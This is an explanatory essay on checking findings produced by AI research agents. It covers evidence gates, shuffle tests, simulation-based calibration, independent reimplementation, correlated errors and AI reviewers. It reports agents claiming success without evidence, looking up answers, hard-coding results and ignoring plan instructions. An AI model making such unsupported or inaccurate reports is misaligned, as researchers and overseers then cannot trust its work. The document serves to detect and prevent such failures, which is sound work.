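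With a complete log, the team can count the attempts, find identical submissions and estimate how unusual the reported result is, which the m-value measures. The log can also show whether the agent looked up the answer. Kohler and colleagues compared every file path and web address their agents had opened with a list of permitted ones. A language model then rated each run, and people inspected the suspicious runs and repeated any in which information had leaked. If a log is too long to read in full, the team can use check-ins to help choose which parts to read first.

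### From each number to its run

A program can keep a claim out of the report until it has found the evidence. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built such a system with two gates. Before a task starts, the agent must name the run it will record, the files it will produce and the expected range of each measurement. The first gate rejects the task if any of these is missing or is a placeholder. After the task, the second gate looks up the run in MLflow, a program that records experiments. It checks that the run finished, that the named files exist and, if the task requires it, that the measurements are in range.

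Chen tested this on eight small tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight, but the checker found no evidence for any of the claims. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the other one. The gates increased the total running time by about 8 percent, from 24 to 26 minutes.

The contrast between zero and seven partly results from the experiment's design. The agent without gates could choose whether to record runs in MLflow, so a missing record does not prove that it failed to do the work. The case for the first gate is also weaker than it looks. Chen counts two of the eight tasks run with only the second gate as false claims, but that gate had rejected both claims, so neither would have reached a report. The first gate mainly saved time by stopping faulty tasks before they ran. It also blocked a task that the system with only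 the second gate had completed and verified.

Each task ran only once in each version, and the model is old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents make unsupported claims. The second gate is still worth having because it adds so little work, but passing it establishes only a narrow claim. In one example, a training run passes if its loss is anywhere between 0 and 5, which would include a model that had learned almost nothing.

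The gate also does not compare the sentences in the report with the files. For that, the team needs something like the claim-to-evidence checker from *Beyond fabrication*. Kohler and colleagues added a search for hard-coded results, meaning any output that the program does not calculate from the data. Together these checks cover most invented and misattributed numbers, which are the hardest errors for a reader of the finished report to see.

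### Fresh seeds and a test for noise

The team next reruns the finished program on new seeds. This rules out luck in training but doesn't check the analysis, which stays the same. If the agent tends to see patterns in noise, its program can report the same spurious pattern on every seed.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* tests for this tendency directly. Its two checks make reasonable changes to the agent's input and record whether the agent's conclusion changes as it should. The results indicate whether the conclusion reflects a stable signal, noise, or an incidental feature of the input. The researchers first tried the checks on artificial data in which they controlled the strength of the signal, and the results tracked that strength.

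When the test was applied to 11 real datasets that OpenAI's Codex had analysed, a "yes" was not well supported by the evidence in six, although a single run could have produced that answer. Codex's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were, so asking an agent how sure it is cannot replace the test.

The checks rest on the principle that a finding should still hold after changes a competent analyst would consider reasonable, such as cleaning the data differently or using a British collection of medical samples instead of a Japanese one. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) calls this principle stability.

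A small team can run its own test by shuffling the outcomes among the rows of a dataset, which removes any real relationship, and asking the agent the same question. Suppose the agent answers "yes" in nine of ten runs on the real data and in six of ten on the shuffled data. A "yes" is then only 1.5 times as likely when there is a relationship as when there is none, which is weak evidence. If the agent answers "yes" in only one of ten shuffled runs, a "yes" is nine times as likely when there is a relationship. Ten extra runs would cost about $32 at the $3.17 per run that Gao and Xiao paid.

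The shuffling test misses confounding, in which a third factor produces a real association that the agent misreads as cause and effect. Suppose richer people both drink more coffee and live longer. Shuffling the data removes the association between coffee and lifespan, so the agent passes the test even if it wrongly concludes from the real data that coffee lengthens life.

### Data with known answers and data nobody has used

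The next test needs data that has played no part in the work. The team keeps this data outside the agent's workspace and scores the final method on it once. If anyone changes the method after seeing the score, the team needs new data. Data from a different time or source makes the test stricter. The flight programs, for example, kept only a third of their improvement when tested on the following year's flights.

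When an agent writes statistical software, the team can also test it on generated data for which they know the right answer. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports on eight projects in which researchers, mostly biologists, had agents repair or rewrite scientific programs. In one, an agent rewrote bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics, in a faster programming language. Earlier tests had compared the new version's results with the original's and missed a bug in the new version.

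The researchers found the bug with simulation-based calibration. In this method, the tester picks a true value at random from the range the program assumes, generates a dataset from it, and has the program estimate the value. A Bayesian program returns many plausible values, so the tester records where the true value ranks among them. Over thousands of datasets, every rank should come up about equally often. With the bug, low ranks were too common. After the repair, all ranks were about equally common.

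Calibration can show that a program calculates what it is supposed to, but not that its assumptions fit the world. Agreement with an older program doesn't by itself show that a new one is correct, because the new program may have copied the old one's mistakes. In another of the projects, a rewritten tool for locating fragments of DNA matched the original on more than 99.8 percent of 10,000 fragments. This is strong evidence that the rewrite is a faithful copy, but not that the original's results are correct.

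### A second implementation

A second agent can now reimplement the method from its description, without seeing the code or the results. About a year before Kohler and colleagues' study, agents did poorly on a much easier version of this task. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, removed functions from the published code of machine-learning papers and asked agents to restore them. The best agent reproduced the results in 36.5 percent of attempts with one function missing and in 9.6 percent with two.

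Kohler and colleagues' agents started with no code. Depending on the agent, 78 to 91 percent of the coefficients they produced had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 percent of the time, so the weakest agents beat that guess by only 10 percentage points. The average cost ranged from $0.93 to $7.54 per paper and the average time from 8 to 35 minutes.

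One mismatch does not prove an error. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 of the papers, the overall grade for a table rarely changed by more than one step on their scale, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent. A team should run two or three re-implementations and look at what they do differently.

The difference often comes from a detail missing from the description. One paper left out which number in its data stood for the Democratic Party. One agent assumed 100, and another worked out the correct value, 200. With an agent's finding, the team has the original code, so it can settle such a question in minutes and then correct the code or the description, whichever was wrong.

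### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose that 16 percent of the improvements an agent claims are real, the rate Shi and colleagues found in the speedrun logs. Suppose also that a fresh test passes 80 percent of the real improvements and 5 percent of the false ones. Of 1,000 claimed improvements, 160 would be real and 840 would not.

| | Real | False | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimed improvements | 160 | 840 | 16% |
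| Pass one fresh test | 128 | 42 | 75% |
| Pass two independent tests | 102 | 2 | 98% |

The same result follows from odds. A real improvement is 16 times as likely to pass as a false one (0.80 / 0.05), so each pass multiplies the odds by 16:

odds after the test = (0.16 / 0.84) × 16 ≈ 3.0, or a probability of 75 percent

A second pass multiplies the odds by 16 again, to about 49 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent. The 75 percent probability after one pass may be enough for deciding what to try next, but it is too low for a result that other people will build on.

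The second test also rejects 26 real improvements that had passed the first, which brings the total lost to 58 of 160. A team that would rather keep a bad idea than miss a good one could retest borderline failures with more seeds.

The quality of the test matters as much as the number of tests. If a test is so small that it detects only 30 percent of real improvements, a pass raises the probability that the improvement is real to only 53 percent. The starting rate matters too. With the 29 percent that Shi and colleagues found for chip design, one pass gives 87 percent. Both starting rates count only new records within a run, so a team would do better to estimate its own rate from past claims it has retested.

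### Copies that repeat the same error

The 98 percent figure is correct only if false claims that pass the first test are no more likely than other false claims to pass the second. They are more likely to pass when both tests contain the same mistake. Suppose half of the 42 false claims passed because of a bug that the second test repeats. Those 21 pass again, along with about one of the other 21. Then 82 percent of the claims that pass both tests are real improvements, and more tests with the same bug will not raise that share.

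In Wu and colleagues' experiment, separate runs repeatedly made the same error. In the nine runs where the agent made its own plan, it had to select eyes for an analysis of how long patients took to reach good vision. The published study had used 5,978 eyes, but in seven of the nine runs the agent selected 5,794, which was 184 too few. Wu and colleagues traced the error to a strict inequality in the code, such as "less than" instead of "at most". The sessions were completely separate, so no agent had copied another.

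A majority vote would have chosen the wrong number by seven to two. The main result would not have raised suspicion either, because every completed run gave a median time to good vision of 2.03 or 2.04 years.

When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, seven of the eight runs that finished selected the right eyes. But the agents shared a new error, repeatedly including the number of injections in the model even though the plan told them to leave it out and explained why. In four of the eight runs, the agents estimated that each additional five letters read on the eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 22 to 26 percent, compared with 43 percent in the original study.

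Two tests are more independent the less they share. Rerunning an experiment with new seeds reuses the code, the data and the model that wrote the code. A re-implementation by another company's model on new data shares only the description and whatever the two models learned in common. The best second test is therefore one that would probably fail if the most plausible mistake had occurred. Someone could have checked the missing eyes, for example, by counting by hand how many lay exactly on the boundary.

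### Reading the claim against the evidence

One of Wu and colleagues' runs would have passed most of the automatic checks. Its program split the patients' histories into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This error inflated the model's concordance, the share of pairs of eyes that it ranks in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867. The agent also reported that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, the reverse of the truth, and called the finding paradoxical.

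The numbers came from the run the report named, so tracing them would not have helped. A person who knew the subject would have stopped at the word "paradoxical" and looked at the code. In nearly all the runs, the written results matched the logs. Reviewers found eight of the 17 written summaries satisfactory in every respect, seven with minor issues and two seriously flawed.

Readers usually need to check only the one sentence that a decision depends on. They can find the number behind it and read the code that selected the data and produced that number. They can then ask whether any result would have led the agent to write a different sentence. If not, the experiment did not test the claim.

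A finding that matches published work still needs this reading. Wu and colleagues found that the original study had broken an assumption of its statistical model and had treated two eyes of one patient as unrelated. The agents did the same and did not test the assumption. When the researchers later told them to run diagnostics, the agents ran one of the standard checks in 17 of 18 runs. A team can therefore put such checks in the instructions, which leaves the reader more time for questions that are harder to anticipate.

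Agents can also look for weaknesses in a claim. Fa and Culjak argue that no result should count as complete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it, since agents have made such attempts almost effortless. To show how easily agents can support either side of a question, they gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, the other that there is no connection, and both succeeded.

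The two agents' results conflict less than their verdicts of "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The first agent found that a 10-unit rise in vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire. The second reported its result per single unit, which converts to an increase of 0.005 points per 10 units, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict it.

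### Whether an AI reviewer can take over the reading

AI reviewers are better at finding specific errors than at judging which research is worth doing. In a test by Luo and colleagues, the AI reviewer recognised flawed projects much more often when given logs and code than when given only the paper. Newer checkers find nearly all the errors in some tests.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and experienced researchers had scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that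 another researcher would agree on 77 percent.

Even the 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 50 percent on average, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of ten guessing models would average about 58 percent. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly a proposal answered it.

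Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

The human standard also has limits. The researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals, and the 77 percent applies to pairs chosen because opinions were clear. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether they would work, so the labels record only what the experts preferred. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

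The benchmark also covers proposals rather than finished findings, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a model would judge a result. For now, a small team can use AI reviewers to search code and logs for specific faults, and have a person decide what a finding is worth.

### Where a proof checker settles the question

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can establish that a theorem follows from the axioms, which all seven checks together cannot do. It reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows fixed rules of logic.

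Most of the problems with agents' experiments don't affect a formally checked proof. A proof is no weaker if the agent failed a thousand times before finding it, whereas a statistically significant result found after a thousand failed analyses is almost worthless. It also doesn't matter whether the instructions told the agent which answer to find, or whether other copies of the model share its blind spots. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a definition that leaves out an important case can make a theorem true but uninteresting.

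Rerunning a program with the same data and seed can show whether it reports an accuracy of 91.6 percent, apart from small differences between machines. The claim that the new recipe improves image classifiers is broader, because it also covers images nobody has collected and models nobody has trained. More tests can make that claim more probable but can't prove it.

Ding and colleagues rank research fields by the checks available to them. Formal proof comes first, followed by programs that anyone can run and by physical measurements, with human judgment and the opinions of other models near the bottom. Fa and Culjak similarly distinguish software from empirical science. They say each round of testing eliminates wrong programs, while each new analysis of old data only adds another plausible explanation. Testing doesn't always catch wrong programs, since the faulty version of bayesm had passed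 its early tests. But a programmer can always write another test, whereas someone analysing old data often cannot get the measurement that would decide between two explanations.

Some agents can order new measurements. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones without human help. Seven only re-ran their own code, and another claimed a success that no outsider had checked. Only one tested its conclusions against physical measurements as it went, and it was built before language-model agents existed. Measurements also need interpreting. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.
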